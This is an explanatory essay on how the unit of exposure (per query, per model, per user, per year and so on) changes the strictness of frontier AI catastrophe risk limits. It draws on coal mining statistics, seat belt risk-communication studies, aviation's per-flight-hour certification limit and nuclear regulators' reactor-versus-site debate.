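# Choosing the Unit of Exposure for Frontier AI Risk Limits

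## What a unit of exposure is and how it changes the strictness of a limit

A risk limit is a stated maximum probability of a defined harm for a stated amount of activity or time. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used figures of this kind for decades. A government or a company could set similar limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the products built on them.

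Every risk limit consists of a harm, a probability, and a unit of exposure. For frontier AI, the harm is a catastrophe, meaning a harm above some severity that the limit's author must state, such as a number of deaths or a sum of damage. The unit of exposure is the amount of activity or time to which the probability applies, such as one flight hour, one calendar year, or one query (a request to an AI model together with its response).

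Without a unit of exposure, the probability and severity determine very little about how strict a limit is. Suppose a regulator allows "a one-in-a-million chance of an AI-caused event that kills a thousand people". If the unit is a year, the limit allows an average of one such event every million years. If the unit is a query and people send a billion queries a day, it allows an average of a thousand such events every day.

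### From a rate to a total

Two formulas carry a limit from one unit to another. Let p be the probability of the harm per unit of activity and n the number of units. The expected number of events is the rate multiplied by the exposure, or pn. The probability of at least one event is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p) is the chance that one unit passes without the harm, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n of them do. When p is small, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is very close to −p, so the expression simplifies to 1 − e^(−pn).

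People often treat the expected number and the probability as one quantity. They nearly coincide while pn is well below one, and then they part. With a rate of one in a million per query:

| Queries | Expected events | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an event, a million queries give one expected event but only a 63% chance of at least one. The average is still one because some runs of a million queries contain more than one event.

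Conversely, to keep the total probability over n units at or below P, the rate per unit must not exceed 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), which is close to P/n when P is small. A 1% ceiling over a billion queries therefore requires a rate of no more than about one in a hundred billion per query.

Apart from the expected number, these calculations all assume that each query's chance of catastrophe is independent of the others. That assumption is doubtful for AI, since one model with one set of flaws answers every query. In the extreme case, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the model has a defect that makes every query fail, and otherwise none fail. The rate per query is still one in a million and the expected number of catastrophes over a million queries is still one, but the probability of at least one drops from 63% to one in a million. Other patterns of dependence can raise that probability, even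 to certainty. A rate per query therefore determines the expected number exactly, but it only loosely constrains the chance of any catastrophe without evidence about how failures cluster.

### Rate limits and total caps

A rate limit restricts the risk per unit of activity, so the total risk it allows grows with the activity. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure per flight hour is a rate limit. A total cap restricts the combined risk of all activity in a period, however much activity there is. Nuclear power's limits per reactor-year are rate limits even though the unit includes time, because a reactor-year is one year of one reactor, and a country that doubles its reactors doubles the total risk allowed.

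A rate limit of a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe per query and a total cap of one in a thousand per year are equivalent at a billion queries a year. At a hundred billion queries, the rate limit allows 0.1 expected catastrophes a year, while the cap still allows only 0.001 and so requires each query to be a hundred times safer than at a billion. As use grows, the rate limit lets the risk to the public grow with it, while the cap requires the developer to do more safety work or forgo some use. Which limit is stricter depends on the amount of use. At ten million queries a year, the rate limit would be a hundred times stricter than the cap.

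The amount of safety work a limit seems to demand, judging by its wording, can be a poor guide to the total risk it permits. A limit of a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe per query seems to require extraordinary engineering, while a limit of a 10% chance per year seems negligent. At a hundred billion queries a year, the two limits are nearly the same.

### Coal: one industry, two trends

American coal mining shows what happens when two units give opposite verdicts on the same workplaces. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, take the case from a 1982 book by the physicist Richard Wilson and his co-author E. A. Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970 the mines became much less risky in accidental deaths per ton of coal, and "marginally riskier" in deaths per employee. The figures that Laird, in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*, gives for the period make "marginally"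 look too mild:

| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.81 | +36% |
| Miners working daily | 483,000 | 144,000 | −70% |
| Output, million tons | 516 | 603 | +17% |

The two rates moved in opposite directions because new machinery roughly quadrupled output per miner. Deaths per miner equal deaths per ton multiplied by tons per miner, so each remaining miner's risk rose even though fewer miners died per ton. On these figures, total deaths per year also fell, from around 600 to around 250.

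Equivalent limits set in two different units stop being equivalent when the ratio between the units changes. If a regulator had correctly converted a per-ton limit into a per-miner limit in 1950, the conversion factor would have been wrong by a factor of four in 1970. For AI, the corresponding ratios include queries per user and compute per query, and there is no reason to expect them to stay constant for twenty years.

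Wilson and Crouch held that deaths per ton of coal is the more appropriate measure from a national point of view, since the country needs a certain amount of coal, while a labour leader may care more about deaths per thousand workers. Laird objects that this framing equates the aggregate measure with the public interest and treats concern for the people who bear the risk as a special interest, which he calls a very powerful normative claim. He also doubts their remedy, that a good analyst should present both results and let the decision-maker choose, because nothing in the method of risk assessment ensures that the analyst will think of all the relevant ways to present the data.

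Laird seems right about this, and the objection also applies to AI, with a complication. Coal's per-worker measure at least counts the people in danger. The people an AI catastrophe would kill may never have sent a query, so the number of users does not measure how many people are at risk.

Some units are also easier to game. Wilson (1986) pointed out in *Summary and Analysis* that risk per ton may be expensive to reduce, but a mine can easily reduce risk per worker by hiring twice as many miners and having each one work alternate weeks. Each miner's risk halves, but the risk per ton and the number of deaths stay the same. A mine could meet a per-worker limit this way without becoming any safer.

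The risk per worker also depends on who is counted as a worker. *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, the official table from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration, lists 8 deaths among 62,246 miners in 2025, or about 0.13 per thousand, so the rise in risk per worker did not last. But the table has included office workers since 1973, and adding people who never go underground lowers the rate even if mining gets no safer.

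### Seat belts: how the unit changes what people think of a risk

The choice of unit can reverse a trend, as it did with coal. It can also change how people respond to a risk that has stayed the same. The usual evidence for this comes from research on seat belts in the late 1970s, when few American motorists wore them.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, estimated that about one car trip in 100,000 ended in a disabling injury for the person making it and one in 3.5 million in a fatal accident. They then assumed 800 trips a year for 50 years, or 40,000 trips, and applied the formula above, explicitly assuming that accidents are independent. The chance of at least one disabling injury was about 0.33 (the expected number is 0.4) and the chance of a fatal accident about 0.01. People across the country made some 163 billion such trips a year, so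 at the same rate about 47,000 trips a year ended in death. A motorist thinking about the next trip and an official thinking about the year can therefore disagree about the risk even when both have the facts right.

The psychological part of their argument was that people ignore very small probabilities because nobody has enough attention to worry about everything. In an earlier experiment, players of a farm-management game could insure against several hazards, each with an expected loss of $495 and a premium of $500. Only 45% insured against a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $49,500, while 73% insured against a one-in-four chance of losing $1,980. Slovic and his co-authors reasoned that the risk from a lifetime of trips might be large enough to concern people even if the risk from a single trip is not.

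They tested the idea on 79 people, mostly students, who had answered a newspaper advertisement. They randomly assigned each person to read the probabilities either per trip or over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the per-trip group, 10% expected to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the per-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

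Besides the unit, the experiment also varied what people read about seat belts. The per-trip group read a statement that belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that they were quite important. Some of the gap, possibly a lot of it, may come from those statements. The study also measured only what people expected to do, and Slovic and colleagues warned that there was no assurance the attitudes would last or affect behaviour.

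A follow-up for the US road safety agency observed seat belt use directly. Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, divided 285 people among eight groups. Five groups saw or heard announcements based on the lifetime odds of one in three. The others got a film about belts with no risk figures, a film about drunk driving, or nothing. A member of the research team posing as a parking attendant noted who was wearing a belt on arrival and departure, at two sessions a month apart.

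Observed belt use rose from 14.4% to 28.5%, but it rose in every group, and the largest increase, 24 percentage points, was in the group that received no message. Schwalm and Slovic suspected that people had noticed what the attendant was doing, or that the questionnaire alone had made them think about belts. Self-reported use, though, favoured the lifetime odds. Among people who encountered the announcement at one session, those who said they now wore belts more often outnumbered those who said less often by 15 percentage points. The margin was 28 points among people who also heard it by telephone 16 times over the following month. But the drunk-driving film, which never mentioned belts, produced a margin of 14 points.

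Later writers have sometimes reported more than these studies found. *Foreground:background salience* (Stone, Sieck and colleagues, 2003) describes 0.00001 per trip and 0.33 over 50 years as formally equivalent, and adds that the 50-year figure produced more risk-avoidant behaviour. The original study measured no behaviour. The two figures are also equivalent only for someone who makes 40,000 trips. A person who makes half as many, at the same rate per trip, faces a lifetime risk of about 0.18. Converting a rate per use into a total risk requires knowing the number of uses, and for AI that number keeps changing.

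Their own experiment better isolates the effect of the denominator. They told 268 students about a toothpaste that cut the number of people who would get serious gum disease from 30 in 5,000 to 15 in 5,000, and asked what they would pay for it. Each student saw the people harmed shown as asterisks, as plain numbers, or in pie charts that also showed the whole population at risk. Showing the denominator made the same improvement look smaller, and students who saw pie charts offered on average 61 cents less than those who saw asterisks and 41 cents less than those who saw numbers.

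There is only weak evidence that the unit changes what people do, but decent evidence that it changes how they judge a number on paper, though this comes mostly from students asked about seat belts and toothpaste. People who read a proposed risk limit are also judging a number on paper. A regulator with a spreadsheet can convert between units and correct for the effect, but a legislator or journalist reading "one in a trillion per query" probably will not.

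### Six candidate units for AI

For frontier AI there are six obvious candidates.

- A limit per model gives each trained model one allowance of risk to cover everything anyone does with it.
- A limit per deployment gives an allowance to each act of making a model available for a given use, whether to outsiders or inside the company.
- A limit per query applies to each request and response, or to each agent-hour (one hour of one AI agent working on its own) where the work does not divide into requests.
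- A limit per user sets an allowance for each person or account with access to a model.
- A limit per unit of compute ties the allowance to the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model.
- A limit per calendar year puts all the activity it covers under one total cap, however many models, users or queries that activity comes to include.

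## Matching the unit to the source of risk: aviation's flight hour

Aviation has the best-known rate limit on catastrophe. Regulators ask aircraft manufacturers to show that any system failure that would kill two or more people has a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour (one hour of flight by one aircraft). The limit covers much less than the total risk of a crash, and the flight hour suits some hazards better than others.

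### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, according to an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular on how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. British regulators took the probability of a severe accident at the time to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of those accidents. They reasoned that severe accidents from these hazards should happen less than once in ten million flight hours.

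That was a limit on the sum of all catastrophic system failures. Checking it meant analysing every hazard and adding up the probabilities, a task the FAA calls "onerous and somewhat impractical". The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each one an equal share of the total. (A failure condition is a dangerous state that one or more failures or errors can bring about.) The arithmetic is:

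1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and kept the number when it revised the circular in August 2024.

The inputs are crude. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the figure of one hundred failure conditions was assumed to avoid a long calculation. Three hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would together reach three times the intended total. The derivation also started from the accident rate of the 1960s, so repeating it with today's much lower rate would give a much stricter limit.

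The FAA warns that the number is not an accident-rate goal or a forecast, and that meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. It also says that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if the manufacturer calculates that the failure will almost never happen.

The rule against single failures also explains how manufacturers can claim so small a probability. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no test of a single aircraft could demonstrate it. Manufacturers multiply larger probabilities that they can measure. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being present, and the remaining part fails once in a million flight hours, so the chance of both is one in a billion per flight hour. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so the FAA also asks manufacturers to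 look for common causes, such as a fire, a loss of power or a maintenance error, that could disable both parts at once. A developer who multiplied the failure rates of several AI safeguards would need similar evidence that no single attack defeats them all.

The probability calculation leaves out some causes of accidents. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on pilot error. Exhaustive testing cannot find every design error in complex, integrated systems, so the FAA accepts a rigorous development process as the safeguard. The circular's definition of the events an analysis must consider excludes sabotage. In AI, the nearest counterparts to design errors and sabotage are flaws that training leaves in a model and deliberate misuse, which account for much of the concern about AI catastrophe. One in a billion is therefore a poor precedent for a limit on these risks, whatever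 the unit.

### Dividing by the length of the flight

The limit applies to what the FAA calls the average probability per flight hour. This is the number of times a failure condition should occur over the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours they fly. In practice, manufacturers usually calculate it from a typical flight:

average probability per flight hour = average probability per flight ÷ average flight length in hours

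The division lets one number serve both a short-haul and a long-haul aircraft. MathPages, in *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, explains the reasoning. The quantity that regulators want to control is deaths per passenger-mile. If a crash kills everyone on board, the number of passengers cancels out, leaving crashes per aircraft-mile. Large airliners all cruise at about the same speed, so crashes per mile are proportional to crashes per hour. The flight hour is thus a stand-in for distance. (The substitution works worst for Concorde, which flew more than twice as fast as other airliners.)

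The flight hour works poorly as a unit for hazards that do not build up with time in the air. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* compares two imaginary systems. One has a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure in every hour of flight. The other has a failure rate of 20 in a billion per hour for the first half hour and is harmless afterward. On a 10-hour flight, each has a 10-in-a-billion chance of failing, which averages to one in a billion per hour.

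On 2-hour flights, the first system's risk per flight falls to 2 in a billion, which is still one in a billion per hour. The second system's risk per flight stays at 10 in a billion because the aircraft still takes off once. That is 5 in a billion per hour, or five times the limit. The second system's hourly risk is higher on shorter flights because aircraft take off more often. In ten million flight hours, they make five million take-offs on 2-hour flights and one million on 10-hour flights.

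That example follows an earlier draft of the circular, which European regulators adopted and the FAA did not. In the 2024 text, the FAA treats such hazards differently. If a failure matters only in certain phases of flight, the manufacturer must not average its risk over the whole flight. The limit then applies per flight, and to convert the result to a figure per flight hour, the manufacturer divides by one hour regardless of how long the flight lasts. Applied to the two imaginary systems, the methods give these results, in billionths per flight hour:

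| | 10-hour flights | 2-hour flights |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, averaged over the flight | 1 | 1 |
| Take-off risk, averaged over the flight | 1 | 5 |
| Take-off risk, 2024 method | 10 | 10 |

The second system passes on the long-haul aircraft under the old method but fails on both aircraft under the new one. It exceeds the limit by a factor of ten, well beyond the factor of three that the FAA may tolerate as still "on the order of" one in a billion.

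MathPages rejects the claim that dividing by flight length stops working when the danger is concentrated at take-off or landing, because the earlier guidance already allowed for failure rates that differ between phases. This objection is sound if the aim is to limit deaths per mile, since averaging holds the long-haul and short-haul aircraft to the same risk per mile. But averaging also lets the long-haul aircraft carry five times as much risk at each take-off, merely because it stays in the air longer afterwards. For take-off hazards, the FAA's method of changing the unit from the hour to the flight seems better, because the later hours don't make the first half hour safer.

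The FAA makes a similar adjustment for hidden failures, which can persist over many flights before anyone finds them. Manufacturers normally measure exposure to such a failure in flight hours, but they should use flight cycles (a take-off and the landing that follows) if the failure depends on cycles. Averages can also mislead, because a slow fluid leak may be harmless on a flight of average length but critical on a longer one. Where the difference is significant, the FAA requires a better model than the average flight.

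An AI agent that works for hours raises the same question. If most of the danger comes from the permissions someone grants the agent at the start of a task, longer tasks will lower its risk per agent-hour without making any task safer.

### Barnett's case for counting boardings

Accident statistics support the FAA's caution about hours. *Number of Yearly Fatalities due to Air Transport Crashes, 1918-2021*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, reports that 50% of accidents happen during landing and 21% during take-off. An aircraft takes off and lands once per flight, whatever the distance. Hours are therefore probably the wrong unit for a passenger's total risk, though they can sensibly be used for limits on component failures.

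In his slides *Airline Safety*, MIT professor Arnold Barnett (2019) calls deaths per 100 million passenger-miles "a troubled statistic". He writes that the length and duration of a flight are virtually unrelated to the risk of dying on it. An airline could therefore lower its deaths per passenger-mile by switching from short routes to long ones, much as a coal mine could game its deaths per miner.

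Barnett long preferred a different measure, the death risk per randomly chosen flight, which is the proportion of passengers killed, averaged over all flights. A crash that kills all 150 people on a full Boeing 737 counts the same as one that kills all 50 on a 737 that is a third full, since both give the same evidence about safety. A crash that kills 28 of 280 passengers counts a tenth as much as one that kills 28 of 28.

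He later found a flaw in it. Passengers do not choose flights at random, because more of them are on large aircraft than on small ones. Between 2008 and 2017, aircraft that suffered deaths carried an average of 62 passengers, against 102 for all scheduled flights. The per-flight figure therefore overstated the risk to an actual passenger. Barnett now prefers passengers killed divided by passengers carried, or death risk per boarding, and remarks ruefully that the point took him 40 years to see. For 2008–17, his two measures gave:

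| Group of countries | Death risk per flight | Death risk per boarding |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional First World | 1 in 21.6 million | 1 in 28.8 million |
| Advancing | 1 in 7.5 million | 1 in 10.9 million |
| Less developed | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |

The choice does not change the order of the groups, but it shifts the level of risk by one to two thirds, which is enough to determine whether a country meets a target.

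The latest figures come from a paper by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, which MIT News reported in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The worldwide risk of death was 1 per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–22, down from 1 per 7.9 million in 2008–17 and 1 per 350,000 in 1968–77. The paper divides countries into three groups, and the risk in the third and least safe group was 36.5 times as high as in the first.

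Changing the unit can also reverse a comparison between flying and driving. The seat belt research of the late 1970s put the risk of a fatal accident at one in 3.5 million per American car trip. Barnett's worldwide figure for 1968–77 is ten times as high per boarding. Suppose, for round numbers, that a flight took ten times as long as a car trip and covered a hundred times the distance. With the risk of driving set to 1 on each measure, the risk of flying was:

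| Unit | Driving | Flying |
|---|---|---|
| Per journey | 1 | 10 |
| Per hour | 1 | 1 |
| Per kilometre | 1 | 0.1 |

The comparison mixes American cars with the world's airlines, so it only shows the size of the effect. Switching from kilometres to hours multiplies each mode's risk by its speed, so trains look safer relative to aircraft and more dangerous relative to cars. None of the three measures is wrong. Someone who has to get from one city to another should compare risks per kilometre, while someone deciding whether to travel at all needs the risk per journey.

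Death risk per boarding measures the risk to passengers but leaves out other people. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that the spread of Covid-19 on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. For the United States, they attribute about 1,200 deaths to it from June 2020 to February 2021, most of which would have been among non-passengers who caught the virus from someone infected while travelling. They keep these deaths separate from the series above. A limit per AI user would likewise leave out harm to people who don't use the AI.

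### What happens to a steady rate when traffic grows

In 1988–97, the worldwide risk to airline passengers was 1 death in 1.3 million boardings. Airlines carried four billion passengers in 2017, so at the 1988–97 risk about 3,100 of them would have died. That many people would fill fifty aircraft of the average size of those on which passengers died in 2008–17. The public would have seen an airliner crash almost every week, even though each flight was as safe as in the 1990s.

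The risk per boarding fell faster than traffic grew. Barnett puts the decline at about 7% a year, which halves the risk each decade. Learmount (2026), in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, reports that airlines now carry about four times as many passengers as in 1980, on about three times as many flights. Between 1978–87 and 2018–22, the risk per boarding fell by a factor of 18. On these figures, expected deaths per year fell by a factor of four to five.

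The one-in-a-billion limit did not tighten during this period, so it cannot by itself explain the improvement. Barnett credits collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, though he does not claim to have established the causes. Accidents and incidents had revealed that the FAA's rules allowed an aircraft to have a hidden failure that could combine with one other failure to cause a disaster. In response, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that the circular accompanies, kept the one-in-a-billion limit and added requirements on hidden failures. Such changes can be slow, and some of the Safety Board recommendations that the rule answers date from 1999.

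The limit itself partly creates the need for this kind of feedback. The FAA's stated objective is that a catastrophic failure condition should not occur on any airliner, but the agency approves one aircraft type at a time. At one in a billion per flight hour, a condition exactly at the limit is expected to occur 0.1 times if the type's fleet flies a hundred million hours. Over a billion hours it is expected to occur once, and a hundred such conditions would together be expected to produce a hundred occurrences. Each new type also gets its own allowance, and no manufacturer is responsible for the total, so someone else has to be.

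Annual death counts vary so much that they take years to show a change in total risk. An earlier MIT News article on Barnett's work gives 12 deaths for 2017 and 473 for 2018, and Barnett prefers to judge the trend a decade at a time for this reason. Learmount's figures for 2025 are 11 fatal accidents and 420 deaths. Accidents were slightly below the average for the latest decade, but deaths were well above it because a single Air India crash at Ahmedabad caused more than half of them. Nobody should wait a decade to count deaths from AI catastrophes. A regulator would have to estimate the total risk from the rate and the amount of use, and act on the estimate before any catastrophe happens.

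Converting a limit on risk per use into a total risk requires a record of use at least as good as aviation's. Manufacturers estimate the average length of a flight from the accumulated hours and flights of similar aircraft, and Barnett can draw on industry data for the number of passengers. An AI company can count the queries it serves, but it cannot count what other people do with a model they have downloaded. The total risk from a downloaded model therefore could not be calculated from its risk per query.

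The rate would also have to describe a risk that grows with use. The risk of component failure does, at least roughly, so the flight hour works for it, and the FAA uses another unit when failures don't increase with hours flown. If the main risk is instead that someone steals a model, or that a model causes harm inside the company before release, a limit per query would barely address it.

Even where a rate is the right form for a limit, AI may lack aviation's advantage of slow growth. Passenger numbers took 45 years to grow fourfold, or about 3% a year, so a 7% annual fall in the risk rate was more than enough to reduce total risk. If the use of an AI system grows tenfold in a year, its risk per query must fall by 90% that year to keep total risk constant.

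## Deciding what counts as one unit: nuclear power's reactor-year

Nuclear regulators state their best-known risk figure per reactor-year. A year is easier to define than a typical flight, so the reactor-year avoids much of the trouble that aviation has had with the flight hour. It is harder to decide whether a limit should apply to each reactor or to the whole site, and American regulators and their advisers have disagreed about this for at least twenty years. Many power stations have two or three reactors, and some newer designs put many small reactors at one station.

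### Core damage frequency and the safety goals

If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel in a reactor's core overheats and can melt, and the accident may release radioactive material. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year.

Engineers estimate core damage frequency by probabilistic risk assessment. Like aircraft manufacturers, they multiply probabilities. They start with how often each event that could cause an accident occurs, then multiply by the probability of each later failure needed to damage the core. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and operators fail to restore cooling in one of five such cases. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/5 = 1/100,000 per reactor-year. Engineers add the frequencies of all such sequences to get the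 core damage frequency.

The usual benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In 1990, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) included it among three goals for certifying new designs. The other two were that large releases of radioactive material should happen less than once per million reactor-years, and that the containment, the structure meant to keep radioactive material in, should fail in fewer than one in ten core-damaging accidents. A design that only just met the core damage and containment goals would have a containment failure once per 100,000 reactor-years. If every such failure caused a large release, that would be ten times the rate the release goal allows.

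An estimate of core damage frequency also depends on which hazards the engineers include. *Scoping Estimates of Multiunit Nuclear Power Plant Site Risks*, an NRC appendix written after the 2011 Fukushima accident, lists estimates for individual plants. For Wolf Creek in Kansas, equipment failures and similar internal events gave about 0.1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, well below the benchmark. Internal fires added about 1.4 in 10,000, which put the plant above it. The NRC cautions that these numbers may differ from the plant owners' analyses. Still, if a limit doesn't name the hazards it covers, estimates for the same plant can differ by a factor of ten even when the unit is the same.

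The NRC's safety goals, adopted in 1986, address harm to people rather than the reactor damage covered by the benchmark. *On The Issue of Integrated Risk*, by the consultant Karl Fleming, reproduces the two numerical goals, which the NRC calls quantitative health objectives. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

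A core damage estimate is much easier to produce than an estimate of deaths. The NRC therefore typically uses core damage frequency as a stand-in for the cancer goal, and the frequency of large early releases as a stand-in for the goal on prompt deaths. The link can be shown with rough numbers. About 2 in 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so the cancer goal comes to about 2 in a million per person per year. A reactor at the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 meets it if a core-damaging accident gives a nearby resident no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer:

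2 in 1,000,000 ÷ 1 in 10,000 = 0.02

The true chance depends on the reactor's size and design, how well its containment works and how quickly people evacuate. White's *Risk Metrics* derives the NRC's stand-in figures and finds they rest on significant conservatisms and assumptions. The benchmark therefore translates the safety goals for a particular kind of plant, and a small reactor with a new type of fuel would need a different one.

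The two measures also have different denominators, which is the source of the dispute over sites. Core damage frequency is measured per reactor, and the health goals are set per nearby resident.

### Reactor or site

Suppose a site has two reactors, and each gives a nearby resident a 1.5-in-a-million annual risk of fatal cancer. Each reactor meets a goal of 2 in a million, but the resident's total risk is about 3 in a million, which exceeds it.

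Whether such a site meets the safety goals depends on the meaning of "plant", which the NRC did not define. The 1986 policy refers to both the "plant" and the "site", but in practice the NRC's staff applied the goals to each reactor. They thought this reasonable because no site had more than three reactors and studies had found the risk from each to be low. They conceded, however, that people nearby face the combined hazard of the whole site. Fleming points out that the owners of several American stations, including Byron and South Texas, used "plant" in their safety reports for a facility with more than one reactor.

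Modular designs, in which several small reactors together produce as much power as one large one, made the question urgent. Fleming was thinking of stations with up to eight modules. In 2005 the NRC's staff considered three ways to treat them. For eight modules and the benchmark of 1 in 10,000, the options work out roughly as follows.

- The staff could leave the practice alone and judge each module separately. Each could then have a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the station as a whole could reach 8 in 10,000.
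- They could divide the goal among the modules, so that each gets 1 in 80,000. This keeps the station's total at 1 in 10,000, but it ignores the fact that an accident in a small core has less radioactive material to release.
- They could assess the combined risk of all modules, disregarding reactor power when judging how well the station prevents accidents and taking it into account when judging how well the station limits the consequences.

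The staff proposed the last option. Fleming found it hard to tell what it meant in practice, but the reasoning behind it seems sound. A station shouldn't be allowed eight times as many accidents just because it has eight small reactors, but its limit should be somewhat looser if each accident would be smaller.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts, concluded that the health goals apply to the whole site, so the combined risk from all its reactors must stay within them. The committee could not agree on how to set the core damage goal, and its report presented two views.

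The staff later took the opposite position on the health goals. In its appendix on multiunit sites, the NRC states that the goals apply to each unit and that none applies to total site risk. It also states that a site is acceptable if its total risk is below the per-unit goals. This is a sensible way to clear a site, but it leaves open what should happen to a site that fails the test.

The committee's reading of the health goals is better because the goals describe the risk to a person living near the plant, and it makes no difference to that person which reactor causes the harm. The staff's position is easier to defend for core damage frequency, which is useful for judging the design of a particular reactor. But the per-reactor number is not enough to determine the risk to a person living nearby.

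### When several reactors fail together

Adding up separate assessments of each reactor doesn't quite give a station's total risk, because one event can damage several reactors. For years most assessments ignored this, and some covered only one of a station's reactors, on the argument that the others were the same.

An exception was the 1983 assessment of Seabrook in New Hampshire, which Fleming describes. Its designers planned two nearly independent reactors, each with its own emergency generators and cooling pumps. The reactors shared their outside power supply and the tunnels that brought in cooling water, and they stood about 500 feet apart, so an earthquake or flood could reach both. The assessment gave these results:

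| What is counted | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|
| Core damage at one particular reactor | 2.3 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Core damage at exactly one of the two reactors | 4.0 in 10,000 per station-year |
| Core damage at both | 0.32 in 10,000 per station-year |
| Any core-damaging accident at the station | 4.3 in 10,000 per station-year |

If accidents at the two reactors had been independent, both would have suffered core damage in the same year about once in 19 million years. The estimate in the assessment was about once in 31,000 years, or about 600 times as often. This surprised Fleming because the reactors shared so little.

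The total for the station, 4.3 in 10,000, is slightly less than twice the figure for one reactor, because an accident that damages both reactors counts once instead of twice. Shared failures make accidents rarer but worse, so someone who looked only at the number of accidents might conclude that they make the site a little safer. Counting damaged cores instead gives exactly twice the figure for one reactor, about 4.6 in 10,000. Later assessments of Seabrook found much lower frequencies after design changes and better modelling, but they covered only one reactor because the second was cancelled.

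An upper bound on the risk of a whole site is possible without a full study of it. The NRC divides the events that start accidents into those that challenge every reactor at once, such as earthquakes, and those that begin at one reactor, such as a pipe break. For a site with n identical reactors, it shows that

site risk < n × R₁ + n² × R₂

where R₁ is one reactor's risk from shared events and R₂ its risk from events that begin at that reactor. Earthquakes are multiplied only by n because each reactor's assessment already includes the earthquakes that damage it. A pipe break is multiplied by n² because it can begin at any of n reactors and, at worst, spread to all n. The assessment of a single reactor doesn't count accidents that spread to it from next door.

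For a station with eight modules, each getting half its risk from each kind of event, the bound is 36 times the risk of one module, compared with eight times by simple addition. The true figure should be well below the bound, which assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of damaged reactors. The NRC's informal calculations suggest that health effects grow more slowly. But the gap between eight and 36 is the part of the risk that depends on how well the modules are isolated from one another, and a limit on each module does not address it.

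After Fukushima, where one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors, the NRC's commissioners told the staff to assess an entire two-reactor site, including its stored spent fuel. The staff expected results no earlier than 2015. In the draft volume on site risk, published in August 2025, Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, give the formula

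site core damage frequency = reactor 1 + reactor 2 − both together

and estimate that, with the reactors at power, core damage at both is 10% as frequent as core damage at one particular reactor. By the formula, the site's frequency is 1.9 times that of a single reactor.

The 10% is an average over very different hazards. When high winds damaged one core, they damaged the other less than 1% of the time. For losses of outside power the share was under 5%, and for the strongest earthquakes it was 90% to 100%. Earthquakes accounted for about half of all double accidents, and failures of the service water system, which cools essential equipment, accounted for another quarter.

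The worst scenario examined was a severe earthquake that threatened the reactors and the spent fuel pools. The operators would have about 10 hours to carry out the emergency measures for the pools and about 22 hours for the reactors, and both jobs need the same portable pumps, water tanks and people. Someone assessing one reactor on its own could easily assume that all of these were available.

Cooper and colleagues did not calculate total site risk. They used a simplified method for double accidents, followed releases and health effects for only a couple of scenarios, and modelled the plant as it stood in 2012. They also argue that a total would provide no insight beyond the separate assessments. That may be true for an engineer looking for weak points, but a regulator needs the total to know whether a site meets a site-wide goal. Fourteen years after asking for the study, the commissioners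 still did not have that total.

### The 2026 rules for new reactors

The newest American reactor licensing rules, known as Part 53, partly settle which unit to use but do not set a numerical limit. They took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Developers of any type or size of reactor may use them instead of the older rules.

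The federal regulation *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (eCFR, 2026) requires an applicant's analysis for each commercial nuclear plant to include "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy "risk performance objectives" acceptable to the NRC. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), such a requirement departs from earlier practice, in which these metrics informed licensing decisions but applicants had no formal duty to meet them.

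The unit is now the plant, which the eCFR's *Part 53* (2026) defines as one or more reactors and the support facilities located with them. Eight modules in one application therefore count as one plant with one set of objectives, which is broadly what the advisory committee wanted for the health goals.

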